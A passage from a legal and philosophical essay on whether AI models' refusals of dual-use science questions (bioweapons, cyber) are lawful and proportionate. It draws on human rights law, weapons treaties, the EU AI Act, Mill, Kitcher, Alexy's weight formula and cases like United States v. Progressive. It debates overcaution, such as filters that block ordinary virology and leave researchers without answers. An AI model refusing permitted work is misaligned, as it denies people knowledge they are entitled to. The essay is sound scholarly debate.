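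Rulings give mixed support for a duty to protect life from uncertain harm. In Cannavacciuolo v Italy (2025), about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had a duty to protect life even though science could not say exactly how the pollution had affected each resident. However, the pollution already existed and only its effects were uncertain, whereas nobody knows whether an attack using an AI model's knowledge will ever happen. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated other rights of Torres Strait Islanders over rising seas, but it rejected their right-to-life claim, partly because the ten to fifteen years before their islands might become uninhabitable left time for protective measures.

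The duty to have laws and institutions against biological attack probably applies to AI, but the Osman duty to step in against a particular danger usually does not. The first duty supports a government that wants to regulate AI, but it doesn't require the government to mandate refusals, because a state could also protect people by making DNA suppliers screen their orders, licensing laboratories, and watching for outbreaks. If it chose filters, it would still have to show that they were the right means under the rules for limiting the right to science.

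Donders and Plozza argue that states can be obliged, and not only permitted, to limit the right to science. If a state knows, or ought to know, that a scientific activity may endanger public health or other people's rights, it should act to prevent or reduce the danger. This seems right for a working recipe for a weapon. But before restricting answers to an ordinary virology question, the state would have to show how answering it contributes to the danger, and neither the general comment nor the European cases remove that requirement.

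### What the weapons treaties add

Treaties on particular weapons set more specific duties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its members to prohibit and prevent anyone on their territory from making or acquiring biological weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 must not help anyone "in any way" to do what it bans, and must apply its prohibitions to private people through criminal law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every UN member, including those outside the treaties, to have laws against private groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against those who assist or finance them. States must also control related materials, which include technology as well as substances.

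None of these texts mentions AI or requires anyone to refuse to answer a question. Whether they prohibit an activity depends largely on its purpose. The biological convention, for example, bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may lawfully hold a dangerous virus. Knowingly coaching a poisoner would be a crime in most countries, but a developer whose model explained to a student how nerve agents affect breathing would not commit one, because criminal assistance normally requires knowledge or intent.

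Both conventions also commit their members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. An order to block all of virology would conflict with that commitment, but one limited to production instructions for a listed agent would be much easier to defend and would carry out a duty that almost every state has accepted.

Computer security has no comparable disarmament treaty. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001 requires its members to punish people who supply hacking tools intending them to be used for crime, but it exempts authorised testing and protection. The UN Committee mentions "massive cyberattacks" in paragraph 26, but only in a list of disasters that states should plan for. International law therefore gives governments a weaker mandate to order refusals in computer security than in biology.

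### Whether life overrides inquiry

One could argue that the right to life takes priority over other rights. The Committee calls it "the supreme right" and a condition for enjoying every other right, and no state may suspend it, even in war.

The right to life cannot be suspended in an emergency, but this does not establish that it outranks the right to science when the two conflict in ordinary times. Article 4 of the ICCPR also prohibits states from suspending the rule against imprisoning people because they cannot meet a contractual debt. Nobody concludes from this that debtors' rights outrank freedom of expression, which states may suspend. The ICESCR, which contains the right to science, has no clause for suspending rights, so the comparison gives life no clear priority over science.

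The Committee writes that the right to life "is not absolute", since lethal force in self-defence can be lawful. Even more relevantly, it says that states should take adequate steps to prevent suicide, but "without violating their other Covenant obligations". If a state may not violate other rights to save one vulnerable person in danger, it can hardly do so to slightly reduce the chance of an attack on unknown people. Strictly, the phrase refers to rights in the ICCPR, such as the right to receive information, but the ICESCR's own conditions for limiting rights lead to much the same conclusion.

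*A Duty to Protect from Science?*, an article on research security, argues that states must reduce harm from science to the lowest practicable level and must also avoid overregulating it. Taken alone, the demand to minimise harm would justify almost any filter, because a developer can nearly always block a little more. The Committee's standard of reasonable measures is lower and easier to reconcile with avoiding overregulation. As an example of a security policy that went wrong, the article cites the "China Initiative", in which US authorities subjected Chinese academics to arbitrary surveillance and prosecution. A verified-access scheme that screened applicants by nationality could repeat that mistake.

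Research also protects life. Paragraph 26 lists AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria among the conditions that states should address. Suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in a million. It then saves one life a year on average. If the same filter delays a treatment that will save 1,000 people a year by a single day, nearly three people die because of the delay. But if the filter lowers the chance of an attack by one in 10,000, it saves 100 lives a year on average, far more than are lost to the delay. Both scenarios are invented, and a government's statement that "life comes first" would not show which is closer to the truth.

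The argument from life still has some force. A laboratory can usually run a delayed experiment later, but a death is irreversible, and an engineered outbreak could kill more people than almost any research delay would. These are reasons to give great weight to possible deaths, including those from diseases that the blocked research might have treated.

### What companies owe

Human rights treaties bind states, so a developer doesn't violate Article 15 of the ICESCR when its model refuses to help a virologist, or Article 6 of the ICCPR when its model helps a murderer. The developer may still break national law in either case.

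The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, partly fill this gap. Under the principles, companies should respect all internationally recognised rights, including those in the ICESCR, even where the state does not. OpenAI therefore has this responsibility even though the United States has not ratified the ICESCR. But the principles are not binding, and nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring them.

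Under the principles, a company should find out how its work may harm people's rights, consult those affected, reduce the harm and offer a way to complain. For a developer, these harms include deaths its model might contribute to and research its filters hinder. When a company cannot deal with everything at once, it should begin with the harms that are most severe or hardest to reverse. This supports building a biological-weapons filter first and lowering its false-alarm rate later, but the company would still have to measure that rate and let blocked researchers appeal.

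The right to science obliges states themselves to prevent private interference with access to knowledge. Donders and Plozza quote General Comment 25's call for a legal duty on private actors to carry out human rights due diligence, "especially in the case of big technology companies". A state could meet that call without forcing any model to answer, for example by requiring developers to publish how often they block legitimate questions, or by forbidding verified-access schemes to discriminate.

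A developer may object that it is free to decline any question, just as a professor may turn down a consultancy or a journal may reject a paper without proving that the refusal was necessary. In the United States, it could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about a model's answers, since the Supreme Court reasoned in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The courts have not settled whether that reasoning extends to a model's answers.

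The usual reply is that AI companies have market power, since only a few offer the most capable models, whereas someone refused by one professor can ask thousands of others. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in Appleby v United Kingdom (2003), where the owner of a private town centre had stopped campaigners from collecting signatures. The campaigners lost because they could campaign elsewhere, but the court said a state might have to intervene if a private ban prevented any effective exercise of freedom of expression.

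Most blocked researchers would lose under that test today, since they still have journals, colleagues and rival models. Their case would improve if the leading developers all blocked the same topics and research in those fields came to depend on AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Common standards may well improve safety, but they could also leave a blocked researcher with no rival model that would help.

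German law offers a middle way. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums. It held that an organiser who opens an event to the general public may not exclude people arbitrarily when exclusion seriously affects their participation in social life. The organiser needs a factual reason and should normally hear the person first. An equivalent rule for AI would give a microbiologist who is refused an answer an explanation and an appeal, but not necessarily the answer. That seems a fair burden for a company with millions of users, as long as the explanation doesn't have to reveal how to evade the filter.

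The argument from public function is weaker. In the United States, constitutional limits apply to a private body on this ground only if it performs a task that traditionally only government has performed, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019). Explaining science has never been such a task. The argument is stronger if a public university or health service adopts one model for its work, because the institution can then negotiate access for its researchers and would share responsibility if it did not try.

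### Whether a refusal has a basis in law

Under Article 4 of the ICESCR, a limit on the right to science must be "determined by law". Donders and Plozza explain that UN bodies take "law" to include unwritten law, but the rule must be accessible, foreseeable and not arbitrary, and a national system of government must take part in making and applying it. A company policy fails the last requirement, and most would also fail on foreseeability. For example, Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August without changing its published policy, so nobody could have learned from it which questions the model would answer.

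Private rules can become law if the state adopts them. In Barthold v Germany (1985), the European Court accepted a veterinary association's advertising rules as "law" because parliament had delegated the power to make them and the regional government had to approve them. No legislature has given AI developers a comparable power. This matters mainly when a state requires or encourages a developer's refusal, because Article 4 governs limits that states impose, not those a developer adopts entirely on its own.

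California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to block certain weapons questions and then quietly stopped, the state's attorney general could sue.

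SB 53 leaves companies to write their own commitments and sets no threshold for when a model must refuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons, but excludes information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a developer to block textbook virology. The law also may not last in its present form. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a policy database, listed it as not yet enacted in July.

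The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that do not. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, and lists safeguards such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users.

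The EU's Court of Justice considered similar filters in Poland v Parliament and Council (2022). The case concerned a 2019 copyright directive that made platforms liable for users' unlawful uploads unless they tried hard enough to stop them. The court treated the resulting filters as a limit that the legislature had placed on freedom of expression, even though the platforms chose the technology, and it accepted that a law can leave that choice to them. It upheld the directive because it required platforms to keep lawful uploads available and let users complain. It also warned that a filter unable to tell lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

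By the same reasoning, refusals that follow from the AI Act are state-backed and have a legal basis, although a court might find the Act too vague about which answers it affects. The Act also lacks the safeguard that mattered most in the copyright case, because it does not guarantee users that a model will keep answering legitimate questions. A researcher could make a serious argument from that omission. The developer's best answer would be that the Act never required it to block that question, which would make the refusal a private choice.

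The White House Accord does much less. Under it, each signatory sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, hires an independent auditor, and forms a board committee to oversee the work. Mascellino reports that the controls must monitor capabilities and risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

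An auditor could report that a filter works as the company intended without asking whether the company should have blocked those questions. So the Accord does not supply the law that Article 4 requires. It could become a step towards one, since its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

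A separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models raises a harder problem. The administration drew it up after an executive order in June 2026 but did not publish it. In a letter of 9 September, the AI policy group ARI and other advocates described the framework as voluntary and the process as confidential, and asked the president to release the text (ARI, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear even which models it covered.

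A voluntary arrangement can still amount to state censorship. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional. There is no public evidence that federal reviewers have asked any developer to block particular scientific answers. If they did so under an unpublished framework, the model's refusal would have the state's backing but no basis in accessible law, and the researcher could not know there was a government decision to challenge.

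## Ways of weighing inquiry against risk to life

If a researcher discovered that an AI model had withheld knowledge and challenged this in court, the judge would eventually have to weigh lost research against possible deaths. The law requires this weighing but largely leaves the method open. Philosophers worked on the problem long before AI models existed, but they mostly considered a scientist, a publisher or a seller of poisons, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a system that answers millions of people.

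### Mill on mobs and poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of free discussion, Mill argues that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that even a true doctrine becomes a prejudice if nobody may contest it. He sets the limit at harm to others. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

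Under the incitement test, an AI model may explain to anyone how a nerve agent affects the body, and it may refuse a user who has just said whom he wants to poison. Most hard cases fall between these two. A chatbot user is usually alone, and making a weapon can take months, so there is rarely anything like a crowd about to turn violent. Applied strictly, the test would protect complete weapon instructions as long as the person who asked for them kept quiet about his plans.

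In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the sale of poisons, which people buy for useful purposes and occasionally for murder. He opposed a ban. He also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible for honest buyers to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose.

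Verified access resembles Mill's register of poison sales, except that Mill's seller would serve everyone who signed. The register deters crime because the police can trace the buyer afterwards. That is a reasonable safeguard against someone who would kill for an inheritance, but a poor one against someone who is willing to die, or whose weapon could spread around the world before anyone checked the register.

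Philip Kitcher points out in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that when Mill argued for free discussion, he was generalising from debates about religious freedom and defending the beliefs by which people decide how to live. His arguments may therefore not cover scientific information such as a laboratory protocol, which is not a belief of that kind.

### Kitcher's case against some research

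Kitcher then uses Mill's own premises to argue against certain research. He imagines scientists investigating whether members of a group are naturally unsuited to certain jobs, an old belief that is part of the reason the group is worse off. The evidence will probably be inconclusive, but a still half-prejudiced public will treat it as proof of the belief. Kitcher concludes that scientists should not do this research, because it can hurt the group and has almost no chance of helping it. He suspects that some work on race and sex differences meets these conditions.

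*Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) objects that key premises of this argument are unconvincing. They are hard to establish, and Kitcher concedes that a full case would need detailed sociological work. He replies that claims of natural inequality have repeatedly won wide acceptance until critics exposed how weak the evidence was. This history supports his premise about bias well, but it is weaker support for his premise that the research has nothing to offer the group.

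In Kitcher's cases, people suffer because the public believes something the evidence doesn't support, whereas weapon instructions are dangerous because they are true. His concern for people who are already disadvantaged still applies, though. He holds that where inquiry unfairly adds to their burdens, "there can be no right to free inquiry". An engineered outbreak would probably kill the most people where health care is worst. But the same places have the most to gain from research on infectious disease, so concern for the worst off doesn't clearly favour either withholding knowledge or sharing it.

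Kitcher also declines to turn his moral conclusion into a ban, because forbidding the research would convince many people that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, which would make the prejudice worse. A developer's refusal is between a scientist's self-restraint and a ban, because the company restricts only its own product but does so for every user.

### Dangerous knowledge in biology

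In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) treat free inquiry as a human right because people can only seek the truth by reasoning with others, but they hold that the right to life can override it. In their view, anyone who wants to censor a piece of research must give a specific reason, such as that it describes a pathogen that is deadly, spreads easily and would be easy to use as a weapon. They estimate the danger by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity, but warn that such probabilities are unreliable, partly because terrorists, scientists and security services react to one another.

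Some proposals would avoid the trade-off between inquiry and risk to life where possible. A journal could publish a result without the details needed to repeat the experiment, and share those details only with people who have security clearance. An AI model could similarly give partial answers and reserve full ones for verified users. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* recommends that scientists ask earlier, when choosing a project, whether a safer one would bring comparable benefits.

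*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* takes Miller and Selgelid's definition as typical of the prevailing view that a single "piece" of research can be dual-use. But danger also depends on who has the knowledge and what skills and equipment they have. Miller and Selgelid can answer that they include the attacker's ability, opportunity and motive in the probability of an attack. That is fair, but it counts against filters that sort questions by topic, because a question's topic is almost no evidence of any of the three.

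*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general concept, which is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a dangerous possibility that is already public, which saves an attacker from searching through many others.

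On this definition almost any useful fact is hazardous, so an official could use the label to justify nearly any secret. Bostrom partly anticipates this problem. He writes that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, that secrecy has historically served special interests, and that exceptions to the norm of truth-seeking can weaken the norm. He doesn't try to measure how common or serious the hazards are. His categories help a developer describe what might go wrong with an answer, but they aren't enough to decide whether to give it.

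In *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge*, Douglas and Savulescu (2010) imagine a biologist who has found a cheap way to make medical viruses on outdated machines. The discovery could bring new treatments to poor countries, but it could also give a devastating weapon to every armed group with such a machine. A reviewer could apply one of three tests. A precautionary test would approve the work only if it posed no serious risk of harm. A harm-benefit test would require the expected benefits to exceed the expected harms. A "proactionary" test would block the work only if the risk of misuse were clear and immediate. Douglas and Savulescu do not choose between these tests, but they reject the idea that pursuing knowledge always takes priority over preventing harm, since nobody would publish an easy and cheap method of destroying humanity.

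In *Whose ethics of knowledge?*, Pierce (2012) asks who would make these decisions, in whose interests, and whether the exercise would work. Pierce warns that putting such an ethics into practice could be "as alarming as what it seeks to prevent". Douglas and Savulescu's paper offers a partial answer, which is that journals and funders already screen research for misuse and might as well do it carefully. But careful judgment doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for others. The question of who decides is especially awkward for AI developers, because their staff set refusal thresholds in private and the companies have a commercial interest in the result.

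### Whether it matters that the answer is available elsewhere

The biologist Ian Ramshaw, whom Miller and Selgelid discuss, thought it was too late for censorship because the scientific literature already contained plenty of dangerous information. Defenders of permissive AI models often argue similarly that open-weight models already make such information available.

The argument succeeds only if an attacker can find the other source, recognise which parts matter, and use them about as well as the model's answer. Miller and Selgelid argue that would-be terrorists may not see what a published study implies, and that a book collecting such studies and explaining their use in weapons would be more dangerous than the scattered originals. A capable AI model can collect and explain the studies in the same way, and can also answer the reader's questions. Its refusal can therefore prevent harm even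 when every fact in the answer is public.

Some people would want the book published so that defenders know what to prepare for. Bostrom observes that suppression can also backfire, because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it. A model that answers twenty questions about a virus and then refuses a similar one likewise gives the user a hint that the withheld answer is valuable.

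The argument that knowledge is available elsewhere is much stronger when the other source is an open-weight model with the same abilities, rather than a library, because that model can explain it just as well. If the attacker can and will use the other model, the first developer's refusal achieves little. But every developer could reason this way about the others, and then all of them would answer.

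Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines the excuse that another scientist will soon make the same discovery. He replies that even a delay can help. Flu researchers paused a controversial line of work for a year in 2012, and a year can be enough to develop defences or regulations. Small delays may also add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. A person can also have reason not to join a group that collectively enables harm, even if their own contribution makes no difference, much as people have reason to limit their carbon emissions.

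The first two replies depend on facts. A month's delay does little good if nobody uses the month, and many attackers would not wait if they could download a substitute the same evening. The third reply does not depend on the delay, but it is the easiest to outweigh, because avoiding complicity is a weak reason to refuse a virologist if the refusal protects nobody.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has tried to make the weighing of rights more orderly. His formula compares three judgments on each side:

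**W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)**

The numerator concerns the right that a measure restricts, here the right to science. I₁ is the intensity of the interference, A₁ is the abstract weight of the right, and R₁ is the reliability of the evidence that the interference will occur. The denominator contains the same three judgments for the right that the measure protects, here the right to life, where I₂ is the harm if the state does nothing. The restriction is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

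Alexy scores intensity and abstract weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and evidence as 1 (certain), ½ (plausible) or ¼ (not evidently false). In his tobacco example, a compulsory health warning interferes lightly with a manufacturer's freedom to trade, while a total ban would interfere seriously.

Suppose a judge gives life an abstract weight of 4 and science 2. A narrow block on help with weapons burdens science only lightly, and such help would plausibly contribute to deaths. A block on all biology burdens science seriously. Once the narrow block is in place, the claim that blocking the rest of biology would save anyone is at best "not evidently false".

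| Measure | Science (I × A × R) | Life (I × A × R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on weapons assistance | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 0.25, justified |
| Extending the block to all biology | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | 2, disproportionate |

These results match what most people would say without a formula, but they would change if a judge assessed the evidence or the harm differently. If the judge found it plausible that the wider block would save lives, its score would fall to 1 and the legislature could choose. The formula also has no obvious place for probability. The table treats the harm to life as serious because death is serious, but a judge might consider it light because each answer raises anyone's chance of dying by a minute amount. The narrow block would then score 1 and the wider one 8.

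The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis attacked the whole approach in a 2009 article, *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* He argued that rights have no common unit, so putting numbers on them disguises moral choices as measurement. Worse, in his view, balancing can give weight to interests that deserve none. He criticised the European Court of Human Rights for allowing Austria to seize a film that offended Catholics. The court had weighed viewers' possible offence against freedom of expression, but he thought it should have asked whether anyone has a right not to be offended.

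Alexy's defenders answer that a court must still make its judgments and justify them in words, and uses the numbers only to record them. The three grades are coarse and aren't meant to be precise. Governments also have to weigh things that may not share a unit; Douglas and Savulescu mention climate policy, peacekeeping and pandemic planning. This seems enough to justify keeping the formula as a checklist. But Tsakyrakis is right that somebody must first decide which considerations count. Lives and research clearly do, whereas a company's fear of an embarrassing headline does not, though it may explain many refusals.

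### An expected-harm calculation

An expected-harm calculation includes probability explicitly, which Alexy's formula does not. All the inputs below are invented for illustration except the size of the uplift, which is taken from a controlled trial of laboratory tasks.

Suppose that one of a million biology questions comes from a capable attacker, and that the model's answer raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, answering all million questions adds 0.004 × 100,000 = 400 expected deaths, or 0.0004 per question.

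"Expected" here means an average over many imagined repetitions. In 249 of every 250 repetitions, the model's help makes no difference, and in the other one, 100,000 people die. To offset the expected deaths, the million answers would have to make a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year available 146 days sooner.

| Change to the invented example | Expected deaths per million questions | Days by which the treatment must arrive sooner to save as many lives |
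|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 146 |
| Attackers are a hundred times rarer | 4 | 1.5 |
| Another source already gives the attacker a 1.3-fold uplift | 100 | 37 |
| Another source already gives the full 1.4-fold uplift | 0 | 0 |
| Only verified users get answers, and one attacker in ten passes the check | 40 | 15 |

The number of attackers matters a great deal and is the hardest input to observe. Nobody can tell from a list of questions whether capable attackers make up one user in a million or one in 100 million. A rate of one in a million could justify a substantial burden on research, while one in 100 million could justify hardly any.

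If the full uplift is available elsewhere, refusing saves nobody, provided the attacker would use the other source. The row with a 1.3-fold uplift is more realistic for a developer whose model is slightly ahead of its rivals. In that case, the model's answer adds only 0.1 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, and a refusal prevents a quarter of the original harm.

Verified access looks very good if it serves most legitimate users. Suppose 90% of legitimate questions come from people who can pass the check. The developer can then answer about 900,000 questions with 40 expected deaths. Answering the other 100,000 would add 360 expected deaths, or 0.0036 per question, which is nine times the original average. The case for refusing everyone without credentials, including harmless amateurs, therefore gets stronger as the scheme works better for people who have them.

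Risk also varies between questions, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a filter blocks only the 10,000 questions closest to weapons work and has a 95% chance of catching the attacker's. It prevents 380 expected deaths, or 0.038 for each question it blocks. Extending the block to the other 990,000 questions would prevent only 20 more, or about 0.00002 each. So the calculation can justify a narrow filter but not a broad one, even though answering every question would lead to 400 expected deaths. It also assumes that the attacker needs only one answer. A narrow filter is less effective against an attacker who can combine many innocent-looking answers, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

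Miller and Selgelid add that counting lives may be one-dimensional, since the rights of people alive today might override future benefits. Such a count also leaves out everything else people want from science. A student who asks out of curiosity how viruses evolve adds nothing to the count, but the right to science protects her too.

### Precaution or a strict burden of proof

A reviewer who accepted the invented figures would block the answers under Douglas and Savulescu's precautionary test, because 400 expected deaths is a serious risk of harm. The same reviewer would probably allow them under the proactionary test, because one attacker in a million users is not a clear and immediate danger. The result of the harm-benefit test would depend on how much the answers speed up research.

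The best argument for precaution is that proof may come too late. If a developer waits for evidence that a model can help someone cause a pandemic, that evidence could come from an actual pandemic. Engineers similarly build a margin of safety into dams and aircraft without waiting for one to fail.

But blocking an answer also has uncertain and possibly irreversible effects. The answer might have contributed to a vaccine against a natural pandemic, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid refusing as well as answering. The precautionary principle in General Comment 25 avoids this contradiction only because limits on research freedom must still meet their own conditions. Douglas and Savulescu note that a precautionary test will also hold back science too much if people tend to overstate risks or underrate benefits.

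Kitcher would favor free inquiry and abandon research only when its social consequences are clearly bad. Miller and Selgelid likewise want the censor to justify each restriction. But justifying a restriction on weapon instructions could require evidence that nobody can safely collect.

Alexy sensibly adds a second rule, that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. Under this rule, a developer could block detailed help with weapons on plausible evidence, since few honest users would lose much, but would need far better evidence to block virology as a whole.

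### Tiny chances of catastrophe

Expected-harm calculations give strange results when the stakes are extreme. Suppose someone claims that answering a question has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of leading to the deaths of all eight billion people. That comes to 0.0008 expected deaths, twice the average per question in the invented example. No experiment could distinguish such a chance from zero, yet in the calculation it would outweigh almost every ordinary benefit of answering.

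Bostrom thinks risks to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and remote. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so counting eight billion deaths arguably understates the loss. His view is hard to dismiss. People insure their houses against fires that will almost certainly never happen, and it would be odd to care less about a risk because more people would die.

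House insurers can estimate risk from records of thousands of fires, but when somebody invents a probability for an imagined catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe determines the result. The same method supports the opposite conclusion, because the answer an AI model withholds has some tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves humanity from a plague. Without evidence about either chance, the calculation provides no reason to refuse.

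Douglas suggests that a clear route from a piece of knowledge to a weapon, together with known groups that want such a weapon, would be evidence that misuse is more likely. A small probability based on such facts should count in full, even if it leads to an uncomfortable answer. A probability based only on the thought that nobody can rule out misuse should carry little weight, or every question in science would become too dangerous to answer. For engineered pathogens, Bostrom does not need the extreme version of the argument, since he denies that the risk is clearly tiny.

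### Whether a helper answers for another person's crime

The 400 deaths would also require someone to commit murder. One may think that this person alone is responsible, and that the developer is no more to blame than the author of a chemistry textbook.

Douglas and Savulescu give three reasons to doubt scientists' claim that they are not to blame when others misuse their work. First, arms dealers make the same excuse, and most people reject it when the risk was obvious and avoidable. Second, an action can be wrong even if the person who took it deserves no blame for what follows. Third, a government making policy must consider misuse even if an individual scientist may ignore it.

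Their comparison with arms needs care because weapons, unlike explanations, are made to injure. Douglas makes a closer comparison, with household chemicals that criminals can turn into illegal drugs. Most people think the manufacturer should consider that risk when deciding what to sell and to whom, but they don't think it must stop selling cleaning products.

Douglas describes a more promising defence, which he calls a division of moral labour. A lawyer may fight for one client because judges keep the system fair. Similarly, scientists could pursue knowledge and leave misuse to regulators, who have better information about threats. Douglas accepts this for most research, but only while regulators are doing their job. When a risk is clear and severe, he thinks the scientist must at least briefly consider it.

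AI developers have a weaker claim to this defence than laboratory scientists do. They largely write their own rules, so there may be no regulator to leave the problem to. They can also see conversations that no outside agency sees, including those in which a user reveals a criminal plan. A developer that ignored such a plan would share responsibility for the crime, but it would bear little or none if it answered an ordinary question from a user who hid his purpose.

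Refusing also harms people, such as patients who die because a treatment arrives later. Many philosophers hold that it is worse to contribute to a death than to fail to prevent one. If they are right, a company may refuse even when refusing and answering would lead to the same number of expected deaths, because assisting a killer is worse than failing to help a patient. A government that ordered the refusal would find it harder to use this argument, since it would be stopping a willing developer from helping researchers.

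## Earlier disputes over withholding dangerous research

Governments stopped people from sharing dangerous knowledge long before chatbots existed, and scientists sometimes withheld it voluntarily. In six disputes between 1979 and December 2026, judges, officials and researchers had to decide what to withhold and on what grounds.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and explained it in an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American magazine. Citing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Department of Energy asked a federal court to stop publication. The government interpreted the Act as making information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never seen a classified document.

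Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction later that month. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he asked whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The test came from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision to let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Progressive accepted that press freedom has limits but argued that its article did not threaten such harm. Warren agreed that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, because that takes a large industrial programme, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, in which people would lose both their lives and their freedom to publish.

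The injunction lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed it on 1 October, and the magazine ran the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

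Warren did not estimate how likely the article was to lead to a war, so his argument rested mainly on the size of the catastrophe. A developer reasons the same way when it blocks a whole topic because the worst outcome would be terrible. The case also shows that an order against one person does little when others can repeat the work. By suing, the government even signaled to amateurs that Morland's version was worth finding. Because an AI model makes such work much easier, its developer has a better reason to refuse than the government had to silence Morland, but only while attackers have no equally good model.

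### Bernstein's encryption program

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. In 1993 the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition under the arms export rules, so he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could read it. The government feared that strong encryption would stop its spies from reading other countries' messages.

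Bernstein sued in 1995. The judges applied a test that the Supreme Court had developed for film censorship. Under that test, officials who license speech must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to suppress anything. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the export rules failed the test. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, objecting that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code mostly does a job, like a machine, and only occasionally expresses ideas.

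The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, although people often cite Bernstein as having settled that code is speech.

The film-censorship test is still a useful standard for AI filters. When a classifier blocks a virologist's question, there is usually no deadline for a decision and no independent reviewer, and under verified access she has to prove her own good faith. If a state ordered the refusal, she could argue that the state had reversed the burden of proof. But her claim would rest on the right to receive information, which is weaker than the right to speak that Bernstein claimed.

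The dissent also matters for AI models. An explanation of why an encryption method is weak expresses an idea, but a working program exploits the weakness as soon as someone runs it. A developer could reasonably give the explanation and withhold the program.

### The bird flu papers

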